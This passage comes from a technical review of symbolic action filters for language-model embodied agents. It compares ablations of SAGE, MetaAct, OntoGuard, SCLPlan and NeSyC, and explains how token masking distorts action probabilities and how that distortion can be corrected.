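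Only the first gain is statistically significant. Bui and colleagues explain the pattern by arguing that more structured planners propose fewer invalid actions for the gate to catch. This explanation fits the order of the four gains, but 0.081 (p = 0.09) isn't much smaller than 0.107, and 38 tasks are too few to show that the gate does nothing for the more structured planners.

### Smaller and larger models

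Bui and colleagues also tested SAGE with and without its checker in VirtualHome, on 305 tasks with three random seeds. They scored the plans using an independent benchmark, the Embodied Agent Interface. The checker raised executability by 3.7 points for a 3-billion-parameter model and 3.6 points for a 7-billion-parameter one, but lowered it by 1.5 points for a 14-billion-parameter one. It didn't change how often any model's plans reached their goals.

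They attribute the result for the largest model to saturation, meaning that its plans were already about as executable as they could be. Saturation would explain a gain of zero but not a loss. The loss may be due to chance or to the filter wrongly blocking valid actions, since its rules came from AI2-THOR and nobody adapted them to VirtualHome.

The checker also reduced redundant steps by 2.7 to 7.4 points, with the largest reduction for the strongest model. Most of its rules don't forbid redundancy, so the model probably dropped redundant steps when it rewrote the plans.

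In Zhao and colleagues' ScienceWorld scores, by contrast, enforcement helped the weakest model least. The two findings are compatible. A weak model proposes more invalid actions (high $f$ in the equation), so a filter improves its executability more, but the model is also less able to finish the task afterwards (low $r$).

### Valid actions that miss the goal

The gap between executability and success is clearest in Liu and colleagues' tests of OntoGuard. Compared with the unfiltered ReAct agent, filtering with rules drawn only from general knowledge raised the share of episodes without a simulator error from about 74 to 91 per cent but left success at about 57 per cent. At least a third of the filtered episodes therefore ran without an error but missed the goal, compared with at least a sixth for ReAct. The filter seems to have removed errors from failed episodes without making those episodes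 succeed.

Ranking planners by executability can even put them in the wrong order. In Bui and colleagues' AI2-THOR tests, the planner that splits tasks into sub-goals had slightly higher step success than the one-call planner (0.63 against 0.60). Human raters who didn't know which planner they were judging gave it a lower task success rate (0.28 against 0.40). SAGE came first on both measures, with 0.71 for step success and 0.53 for task success. The raters judged only 72 items, so the order of the other two on task success could be due to chance. Bui and colleagues used human raters because their automated checks of task success were unreliable; one check passed only 8 per cent of the reference plans.

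Current models fail in the same way. In *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?*, Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested ten models that read both images and text. One task was to clean a bar of soap and put it in the bath. A DeepSeek model cleaned the soap and placed it in an object called "Bathtub". The simulator allowed this, but the goal required "BathtubBasin", the part that holds water. The agent stopped with one of three goal conditions met. Two other models made the same mistake but noticed it and moved the soap.

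No precondition rule would have caught this, because the robot can put soap there. A filter would need to know the goal to block the action, and it would then be doing part of the planning.

### Filters and search

A search program can also do the planning. Albinhassan and colleagues tested their constrained decoding and tree search separately and together, using the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model and the same symbolic starting state each time.

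| | VirtualHome | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 61.0% | 15.4% |
| Constraints only | 98.5% | 32.3% |
| Search only | 99.0% | 29.2% |
| Both | 99.0% | 95.5% |

In VirtualHome, constraints raised success by 37.5 percentage points without search but made no difference with search. In ALFWorld, they added 16.9 points without search and 66.3 points with it. If the separate gains from constraints and search had simply added together in ALFWorld, success would have been about 46 per cent, less than half of what the combination achieved.

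The difference lies mainly in $r$. Without search, constraints rescued only about one in five of the ALFWorld tasks that the model had been failing. With search, they rescued 94 per cent. Constraints alone stopped the model from writing impossible actions, but it still took whichever possible action looked best at the time, which often failed in long tasks. Search alone puts much of its effort into plans that contain an impossible step.

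VirtualHome tasks are easier than ALFWorld tasks to finish by taking one sensible step after another. Successful VirtualHome plans averaged 6.4 actions and never exceeded eight. In ALFWorld, successful plans averaged 8.0 actions but took up to 30, and the agent had to keep track of more individual objects and containers.

The first three ALFWorld percentages match whole numbers of tasks out of 65 but not out of 134, so Albinhassan and colleagues may have run those versions on a subset. The gap between 32 and 95 per cent is far too wide for that to explain.

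Letting the model reason at length before answering did not make up for the absence of the two components. It completed 59.0 per cent of the VirtualHome tasks and 16.9 per cent of the ALFWorld tasks, about the same as without the extra reasoning.

### What whole-system scores hide

Most published studies compare a complete new system with an older agent, which can make a filter look far more effective than it is. Zhao and colleagues' MetaAct completed 95.5 per cent of the ALFWorld tasks, 14 more tasks than ReAct with the same language model. But its filter had no rules for ALFWorld, so the whole difference comes from other parts of the system. Reflexion, which writes lessons for itself and has no filter, also scored 95.5 per cent.

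Those 14 tasks are a useful comparison for the filter in Wen and colleagues' experiment, which raised the number of completed tasks by 12 when used alongside the memory. Differences in prompts, memory and retries can affect task success as much as that filter did.

The same problem affects scores where the filter had rules. In ScienceWorld, MetaAct's average score was 34.6 points higher than ReAct's, but enforcing the rules added only about 10 points when Zhao and colleagues kept the rest of the agent fixed.

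The unexplained gap is even larger in OntoGuard's published scores. OntoGuard averaged 53 points more than ReAct on ScienceWorld, but when Liu and colleagues removed both of its rule sets, its average fell by only about 11 points, to 78.7.

Part of the remaining gap may not be real. On task 1-1, ReAct has an average score of 3.52 out of 100 in one table and a success rate of 69.67 per cent in another. Each success counts as 100 points, so the two figures can't come from the same runs. The comparison between results with and without the rules is more trustworthy, though it uses the best of three runs.

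### Tasks that are too easy or too hard

A filter can't raise the success rate much if the agent already completes nearly every task. In Zhao and colleagues' ALFWorld tests, three methods without a filter completed between 94.0 and 95.5 per cent of tasks. At 95.5 per cent, the agent fails only six of the 134 tasks. Even if adding a filter let it complete five of those six without causing any new failures, the improvement would miss the usual threshold for statistical significance (p ≈ 0.06).

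Bui and colleagues found the same ceiling in AI2-THOR. They scored plans for completeness, the share of a task's required objects that appear in the plan. Every strong planner that used sub-goals got full marks on 52 per cent of the task instances, and SAGE did no better overall than the best of them.

They then made harder tasks by combining two or three goals in the same room. SAGE's completeness was between 0.06 and 0.23 higher than that of a competing planner with sub-goals and worked examples. They say the lead grows as the language model gets weaker, but this depends on the choice of competitor. With the 3-billion-parameter model, where SAGE led by 0.23, the simple one-call planner beat that competitor and trailed SAGE by only 0.10. Against the better alternative for each model, SAGE led by 0.10, 0.08, 0.06 and 0.12 from the smallest model to the largest, which shows no clear trend.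 These results also compare whole systems, so they don't measure what the gate contributes.

Very hard tasks are just as uninformative. When Bui and colleagues tried ALFWorld with a 7-billion-parameter model, every step ran, so a filter had no invalid actions to remove. The planners completed at most 4 per cent of the tasks, too few to tell a good planner from a bad one.

On harder benchmarks, strong models still fail often enough that a filter's effect can be measured. Huang and colleagues tested agents that worked from images on 40 tasks from ALFWorld and ALFRED, the collection of household tasks on which ALFWorld builds. The two best models, OpenAI's Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon, completed 29 and 30 tasks, while the three open-weight models each completed between 4 and 8. *EmbodiedLab* (2026) has agents run experiments to find things out, and the best one, Claude Opus 5.5, succeeded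 on 41.4 per cent of the tasks.

### What the gains cost

A filter's effect on token use depends on where it acts. Albinhassan and colleagues' full method, which uses constrained decoding, generated up to 1.5 times fewer tokens than unconstrained search and up to 4 times fewer than letting the model reason at length. Their agent also looked at four to six images per task, compared with 13 to 34 for models that chose each action from a new image, but this saving comes from exploring before planning rather than from the filter.

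A filter that checks finished proposals uses more tokens because the agent has to retry rejected ones. In ScienceWorld, MetaAct used about 85,000 tokens per episode and ReAct about 44,000. Some of the increase occurs because an agent that avoids a fatal mistake keeps acting for longer. Writing the rules took about 21,000 more tokens per task type, but only once.

The extra tokens alone probably don't explain the higher scores. Reflexion used 138,000 tokens per ScienceWorld episode and averaged 53.5 points, while MetaAct averaged 62.1. Another alternative to a filter is AutoGen, a framework in which several copies of a model work together, which averaged 54.6 points with only 28,000 tokens. A designer with a tight budget might reasonably start with AutoGen, unless breaking a rule has consequences that the score doesn't measure.

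### Do stronger models still need filters?

Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues (2026) report in *AutoHarness* that illegal moves caused 78 per cent of Gemini-2.5-Flash's losses in a chess competition. They had the same model write a program to prevent illegal moves and revise it using feedback from the games. The resulting programs prevented every illegal move in 145 text games, and with them Flash outperformed the larger Gemini-2.5-Pro. An illegal move can lose a game outright, so $f$ was very high, and the filter helped more than a larger model did.

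Models have since become much better at working out which actions are possible. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) gave models 360 new planning problems written in PDDL, from stacking blocks to routing lifts. GPT-3.5 solved none of them, GPT-4.1 solved 20, GPT-5 solved 205 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245. The best conventional planning program solved 234. Some of the valid plans had more than 200 steps. A model that made one mistake per hundred steps would complete 200 steps without an error only about 13 per cent of the time.

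Familiar words explain only part of this. When Corrêa and colleagues replaced every name with a random string, Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 231 problems, but GPT-5's total fell to 152.

These results weaken the argument that language models can't reason about preconditions. They are less informative about a robot in a kitchen, because the prompt contained every precondition, every effect and the complete starting state. A household agent usually has to discover whether the microwave is open, and may not know the simulator's rules. Gemini 3.1 Pro also failed to solve 115 of the problems. Corrêa and colleagues ran every plan through VAL, a program that checks plans against the PDDL rules, and discarded the invalid ones. They point out that the models themselves can't guarantee a valid plan. Anyone who has the PDDL file can run the same check with almost no computation, so it is worth keeping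 even when the planner improves.

Newer models still produce output that can't run, though often for simpler reasons than a missing precondition. *ROSE* (2026) tests whether models can turn what they see into clicks. Invalid output accounted for 57 per cent of one Claude model's failed clicks and 55 per cent of another's. GPT-5.5 passed 89.7 per cent of the time, and most of its errors were valid answers with the wrong number of items.

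Huang and colleagues found many faults of this kind when models controlled a simulated robot arm by writing code. Each episode of the CALVIN benchmark has five goals in a row. Ten models attempted ten episodes each, and at least 65 of the 100 episodes had an execution error. For one Qwen model, 95 of the 103 rounds with errors contained faulty syntax. A format check would catch these mistakes, but a rule about open doors would not.

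Repairing the code was rarely enough to complete the task. In 62 of the 65 episodes, the agent later ran code without an error, but it completed all five goals in only three. Even without any execution errors, it completed all five in only six of 30 episodes. That higher success rate is perhaps because stronger models write cleaner code.

*RoboQuest* (2026) analyzes the failures of GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol in tasks where robots must search for and inspect objects. The models failed most episodes, although they could reliably perform the physical skills when given the hidden information. Some never opened the right hiding place. Others caused side effects, such as tipping a mug to read its label and spilling the balls inside. A filter could prevent the spill only if its symbolic state recorded that the mug contained balls, which is the kind of fact the agent was supposed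 to discover.

None of the household experiments that switched a filter on and off used a model as strong as these. As models improve, $f$ should fall and $r$ should rise, but $h$ needn't fall, because a bad rule blocks a legitimate action whichever model proposes it. If 2 per cent of episodes fail through invalid actions and the agent can finish nine in ten of those once the filter steps in, the equation gives a gain of 1.8 points before false blocks. False blocks that ruin 2 per cent of episodes would more than cancel this gain. A filter that helped an older model can therefore lower the success rate of its replacement, so designers should repeat the test when they upgrade the model.

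The success rate also doesn't measure damage done along the way. A robot that bangs a mug against a closed microwave, then opens the door and finishes the job, counts as a success. On real hardware, a filter that prevents such collisions may be worth having even if it doesn't raise the success rate.

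## How can the model keep its flexibility behind a filter?

If a filter left only one admissible action at every step, the rules would determine the whole plan and the language model would add nothing. A model is useful because it can judge which of several possible actions suits the task, find routes the designers didn't foresee, and keep working when the room has changed. A filter can interfere with these abilities by distorting the model's ranking of the admissible actions, blocking valid routes, or enforcing outdated rules.

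### Masking actions and masking tokens

A mask over whole actions keeps the model's odds between the admissible ones, but a mask over tokens can change them.

Suppose an agent has to heat a plate. It is holding the plate in front of a closed microwave, next to a counter. The model would start its next action with "put" with probability 0.8 and "open" with probability 0.2. After "put", it would continue with "plate in microwave" with probability 0.9 and "plate on counter" with probability 0.1. The filter forbids "put plate in microwave". After "open", the model always writes "microwave".

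| Action | Model alone | Mask on whole actions | Mask on tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put plate in microwave | 0.72 | 0 | 0 |
| Put plate on counter | 0.08 | 0.29 | 0.80 |
| Open microwave | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.20 |

The mask on whole actions deletes the 0.72 and divides the other two probabilities by the remaining 0.28. The token mask has to allow "put", because a valid action begins with it, so the model still picks "put" 80 per cent of the time. The mask then deletes the ending "in microwave", and the whole 0.8 goes to putting the plate on the counter. Without a mask, the model was 2.5 times as likely to open the microwave as to put the plate on the counter, but with the token mask it is 4 times as likely to choose the counter. At temperature 0, the agent with the token mask would put the plate on the counter every time.

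*AdapTrack* (2025) derives the size of this distortion. At each token, the mask divides the probabilities of the allowed tokens by their total. After "put plate", the allowed tokens hold only a tenth of the model's probability, so "put plate on counter" becomes ten times as likely relative to "open microwave", where the mask removed nothing. The bias therefore favours actions that begin like a forbidden one. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) warns that this bias can steer a model away from correct solutions.

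The effect can be much larger than in this example. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu et al., 2026) describes a grammar that allows 17 strings of five digits: 00000 and the 16 strings of zeros and ones that begin with 1. A model that assigns every string the same probability should write 00000 one time in 17, but with a token mask it does so half the time.

### Correcting the distortion

The exact correction multiplies each token's probability by the chance that the model would go on to finish a valid action. In the form given in *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026),

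$$p(v \mid u, \text{valid}) = p(v \mid u)\,\frac{h(uv)}{h(u)},$$

where $u$ is the text so far, $v$ is the next token, and $h$ is the probability that the model, writing freely from that point, ends with something valid. In the example, $h$ is 0.28 at the start, 0.1 after "put" and 1 after "open". The corrected probabilities are 0.8 × 0.1 / 0.28 = 0.29 for "put" and 0.2 × 1 / 0.28 = 0.71 for "open", the same as with the mask on whole actions.

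For long outputs, nobody can compute $h$ exactly, because it depends on every possible continuation. Rejection sampling avoids this computation by having the model write complete outputs and a program discard the invalid ones. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) points out that this method keeps the right probabilities but may take any number of tries. In the example, it would take between three and four tries on average.

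Özgü and colleagues instead train a small model on 1,000 unconstrained outputs per grammar to estimate $h$. The model uses information the masking program already tracks, such as which words could still complete the current one. On database queries and bit-vector expressions, the method brought the output probabilities roughly four to five times closer to the correct ones than masking alone, as measured by KL divergence. It took at most 1.25 times as long as plain masking, while a method based on repeated sampling took up to 20 times as long.

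Other corrections apply during sampling or training. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (2026) uses sequential Monte Carlo sampling, which extends several partial outputs in parallel and reweights them along the way. *GrammarRL* (2026) trains the model with the mask on and rewards it for complete outputs, so the model can learn to compensate for the mask.

These methods mostly target fixed grammars, whereas the set of valid household actions changes whenever the agent opens a door. A correction like that of Özgü and colleagues would therefore probably need the symbolic state as an extra input. If the list of valid actions is short, scoring each action as a whole is simpler.

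The model's odds can be wrong even when the filter preserves them perfectly. In the example, the whole-action mask still sends the plate to the counter 29 per cent of the time, because the model set its odds as if the microwave were open. If the filter returns a reason for the block, the model can revise its odds.

### Separating progress from feasibility

A filter takes away more flexibility if its rules specify how to do a task as well as which actions are possible. Wen and colleagues use rules only for feasibility, meaning whether the environment will accept an action. They leave progress, meaning what to do next to reach the goal, to the language model and a memory of successful episodes.

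To build the memory, a language model splits each successful training episode into stages, such as finding the mug, heating it and putting it on the shelf, and stores each stage with the actions that completed it. For a new task, the system retrieves the three most similar tasks, and the model uses them to write an outline. While the agent works, its prompt also includes excerpts from similar stages in earlier episodes, and a separate model call determines when to move on to the next stage. The outline and excerpts are soft preferences, so the agent can depart from them if they don't suit the room.

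Wen and colleagues compared four versions of the memory on 50 ALFWorld tasks, with the same filter each time:

| Memory | Task success rate | Average steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 21.22 |
| Whole episodes from similar tasks | 84% | 21.64 |
| Outline, with examples from similar tasks | 92% | 16.42 |
| Outline, with examples from similar stages | 94% | 16.18 |

They conclude that the outline matters more than the retrieved examples, and that a whole episode can distract the agent when it doesn't match the current stage. The fall of about five steps supports this better than the success rates, which differ by at most five tasks, a gap that could easily be due to chance. In TextCraft, they left out the excerpts from similar stages because recipes vary too much from task to task.

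### Exemptions and abstention

OntoGuard learns rules from experts about the order in which an agent must do the steps of a task. To leave room for exploration, Liu and colleagues exempt "free-flow actions" from these rules, meaning actions that mostly come in the first few steps of expert episodes across many kinds of task. These actions must still pass the physical checks.

This exemption depends on when experts take an action rather than on what could go wrong, so it helps little when an agent finds a shortcut later, as happened in the task of finding the longest-lived animal. A designer could instead exempt any action the agent can easily undo, at any point in the task.

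Zhao and colleagues' method adds learned rules for a task type only if a candidate passes the replay test. In ScienceWorld, it abstained on 20 of the 30 task types. Over three seeds, the agent scored 3.7 points higher on those 20 types than an agent with hand-written rules for them. On the ten types with learned rules, it scored 5.3 points lower than with hand-written ones. The intervals for both differences include zero (−11.3 to +18.7 and −15.8 to +5.2), so abstaining may not have lowered scores, but the experiment is too small to be sure.

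When Zhao and colleagues accepted more rules by removing the replay test, the average score fell from 50.8 to 48.4. The rules' coverage rose from 21 to 43 per cent, but harmful blocking also rose, from zero to 6.9 per cent.

### Repairing only what failed

After a block or a failure, a system can also keep most of the model's existing plan. SAGE does this by rewriting only the rest of the failed sub-goal, which more than halved the number of model calls per recovery. On longer tasks that combined several goals, Bui and colleagues found that methods rewriting the whole remaining plan needed 2.6 to 3.3 times as many calls as SAGE.

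However, repairing only one sub-goal can leave a later one wrong. Suppose the microwave breaks and the model rewrites the sub-goal "heat the mug" to use the stove. If the next sub-goal begins with taking the mug out of the microwave, SAGE leaves that step unchanged even though it is now wrong. The monitor may catch the mistake later, but then another repair is needed. Bui and colleagues' tests don't show how often this happens, because every method always recovered.

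### Two planners that check each other

SCLPlan, the system in *Constrained Natural Language Action Planning for Resilient Embodied Systems*, repairs the model's proposals instead of rejecting them. It combines a language model with a symbolic planner, a program that searches for a sequence of actions leading from the current state to a goal. It works in a loop:

1. The language model translates the task into a formal goal in PDDL.
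2. The symbolic planner looks for a complete plan. If it finds one, the agent carries it out.
3. If there is no such plan, or if an action fails, the language model proposes the next action.
4. The symbolic planner looks for a way to make that action's preconditions true. If they already hold, the agent executes the action. If not, the agent first takes the steps that the planner found.
5. The loop starts again with the updated state.

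If the model proposes putting the plate in the closed microwave, the planner adds "open microwave" and the agent then carries out the proposed action. The model doesn't have to identify the problem. But the repair step only checks whether an action is possible, so if the model mistakenly proposed putting the plate in the fridge, the planner would open the fridge.

The table gives success rates with GPT-4o. The open-ended tasks took place in AI2-THOR, and the robot was Spot.

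| | ALFWorld, 134 tasks | Open-ended, 16 tasks | Real robot, 10 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 61.9% | 31.2% | 50% |
| Language model with repaired preconditions | 97.0% | 75.0% | 70% |
| Full SCLPlan | 98.5% | 93.8% | 100% |
| Symbolic planner alone | – | – | 30% |

SCLPlan completed 99.3 per cent of the ALFWorld tasks with the smaller GPT-4o-mini. This result is weak evidence about the model's flexibility, because the symbolic planner found a complete plan in at least 94 per cent of the tasks with either model and supplied more than three quarters of the actions. The language model mainly translated the instruction and found the objects.

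The open-ended tasks are more informative. In one of them, "Cook an egg", the agent has no "cook" action and has to work out how to use the stove or another appliance. On these tasks, the symbolic planner found a complete plan only 0.4 to 1.6 per cent of the time, and the language model supplied about 64 per cent of the actions. About a quarter of GPT-4o's proposals were invalid, and the planner repaired 96 per cent of those. With GPT-4o-mini, repairing preconditions raised the number of completed tasks from 1 to 11, but the full system completed only 10.

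In one of the robot tasks, Spot had to put a bag next to a traffic cone. A person had the bag and would hand it over only in return for a drink. The symbolic planner, used on its own, failed because it couldn't predict what the person would ask for, while all three versions with a language model succeeded.

The robot results come from a single attempt at each task. SCLPlan completed every task that the language model completed alone, plus five more, a difference that would arise by chance about 6 per cent of the time if the two were equally good. The version with repaired preconditions but no complete plans completed five tasks that the language model failed, but failed three that the language model completed, so either the repairs sometimes caused failures or the results vary considerably between attempts.

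SCLPlan needs only a partial description of the environment, because the language model handles what the description leaves out. The paper concludes that "one loses nothing" with the hybrid approach. This is plausible when rules are missing, but not when they are wrong. For example, if the planner used ViPlan's empty-hand rule in ALFWorld, it would add needless steps for putting things down, though this would do less harm than a filter that only blocks actions.

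### Revising rules when the world changes

Choi, Park and colleagues (2025), in *NESYC*, built an agent that revises its rules as it works. A language model proposes rules about preconditions and effects based on past actions, and a logic program scores each set of rules:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{successful actions that the rules allow}}{\text{all successful actions}} - \frac{\text{failed actions that the rules allow}}{\text{all failed actions}}.$$

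Rules that allow everything or block everything score zero. Actions from the current environment count for more than older ones, so recent evidence can overturn a rule that used to work. A symbolic planner then uses the best rules to choose actions. When an action fails, the agent adds it to the examples and revises the rules.

In a test with a real robot arm, the agent had a rule that cylindrical objects need a power grip, which uses the whole hand. The rule failed on the flat discs of a Tower of Hanoi puzzle. The agent then added an exception for disc-shaped objects, which need a precision grip, and completed the task.

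Choi and colleagues compared NeSyC with AutoGen and with CLMASP, whose expert rules never change. RLBench is a set of tasks for a simulated robot arm. The table gives success rates in per cent.

| | Nothing changes | Objects change unpredictably | Objects, goals and preconditions change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, CLMASP | 88.5 | 58.8 | 23.8 |
| ALFWorld, NeSyC | 82.9 | 78.9 | 70.7 |
| ALFWorld, AutoGen | 58.5 | 51.2 | 30.9 |
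| RLBench, CLMASP | 94.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| RLBench, NeSyC | 85.5 | 81.5 | 79.0 |
| RLBench, AutoGen | 43.3 | 23.3 | 21.7 |

The fixed rules worked best when nothing changed and failed badly when everything did. Outdated rules can't explain the whole drop, because CLMASP had already lost 30 points in ALFWorld and failed every RLBench task in the middle column, where the preconditions stay the same. NeSyC also updates its symbolic state and makes a new plan after each action, which probably accounts for much of its advantage there.

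NeSyC gets its flexibility from changing its rules, rather than from letting a model choose freely among valid actions. When Choi and colleagues replaced the symbolic planner with a language model that reasoned step by step, the success rate on ALFWorld fell from 82.9 to 69.1 per cent in the static setting and from 70.7 to 24.4 per cent in the setting that changed most.

Revision also depends on good information about what went wrong. In the real-robot tests, the agent succeeded in 22 per cent of unchanging tasks when it learned only whether each action had worked, and in 67 per cent when a language model also described the cause of any failure. When the language model suggested corrections as well, success fell to 56 per cent, because the suggestions often introduced errors. These percentages match whole numbers out of nine, so each difference amounts to a few attempts. Revision requires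 a capable language model too. Repeated revision raised success from 64.2 to 90.2 per cent with GPT-4o but lowered it slightly with the much smaller Llama-3-8B.

A harder problem is that failures reveal rules that are too loose much more readily than rules that are too strict. The agent soon tries something that a loose rule wrongly allows and fails, but it never tries the action that would prove a strict rule wrong. The problem with the gripping rule was discovered only because the grip it required didn't work. If the power grip had merely been slow, nothing would have failed and the rule would have stayed. This may partly explain why, in the altered Mars worlds that Lee and colleagues tested, NeSyC's rules became so restrictive that its agent kept waiting.

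An agent sometimes has to try a forbidden action to find out whether a rule is too strict, ideally in a simulator or where it can undo the result. The fallback in Wen and colleagues' system does this by accident when it executes an action that the rules have rejected five times. The environment's feedback then shows whether the rules were right. The system could use this feedback to revise the rules, but it doesn't.

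Rules that rarely apply are also hard to judge in use. Zhao and colleagues' system can retire an unhelpful rule only after four uses, and just 2 of the 23 ScienceWorld rules were used that many times.

### Are rules too rigid for an open world?

Critics argue that rule-based agents will always be too rigid for places that their designers can't fully describe. Wen and colleagues say that earlier systems often "lack the flexibility required for complex and highly variable long-horizon tasks". Liu and colleagues accept that OntoGuard's fixed rules may limit it where physical rules change quickly. The results for CLMASP and for the symbolic planner on Spot, which completed three out of ten tasks, also support this criticism.

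In both of those systems, though, a symbolic planner chooses every action, so it needs a description of everything relevant to the task. A filter needs only the preconditions it enforces. If a rule is missing, the filter lets some invalid actions through, but the model can still act. Physical preconditions also vary less than the layout of a house or the wording of a task. Bui and colleagues used SAGE unchanged in 70 unseen houses, and 98.5 per cent of its planned steps satisfied the rules. This figure can't show that the rules were right for those houses, but when the researchers separately learned rules from such houses, they recovered most of the same ones.

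The reply is less convincing when the mechanics change. Suppose someone installs a microwave whose door opens automatically when the robot approaches. The symbolic state still lists the door as closed, so the filter requires an "open" action that the robot can't perform on a door without a handle. Changes like this make it less likely that a blocked action is invalid, and that likelihood can fall below the threshold that justifies blocking. The system could then turn the rule into a written warning until it has new evidence, so that the model can try the action.

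More expressive rules don't always solve the problem either. Zhao and colleagues found that seven of ten rejected candidates described the agent leaving the place where it needed to work, which their five original templates couldn't express. After they added a sixth template for this, the method produced verified rules for 8, 9 and 9 of 16 task types over three runs, compared with 8, 9 and 10 before.

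A rule can also use only the facts in the symbolic state. NeSyC's exception for the Hanoi discs works because the robot can tell that an object is disc-shaped. A language model can suggest a new fact to include, such as whether a door has a handle, but the robot still needs a way to detect it.
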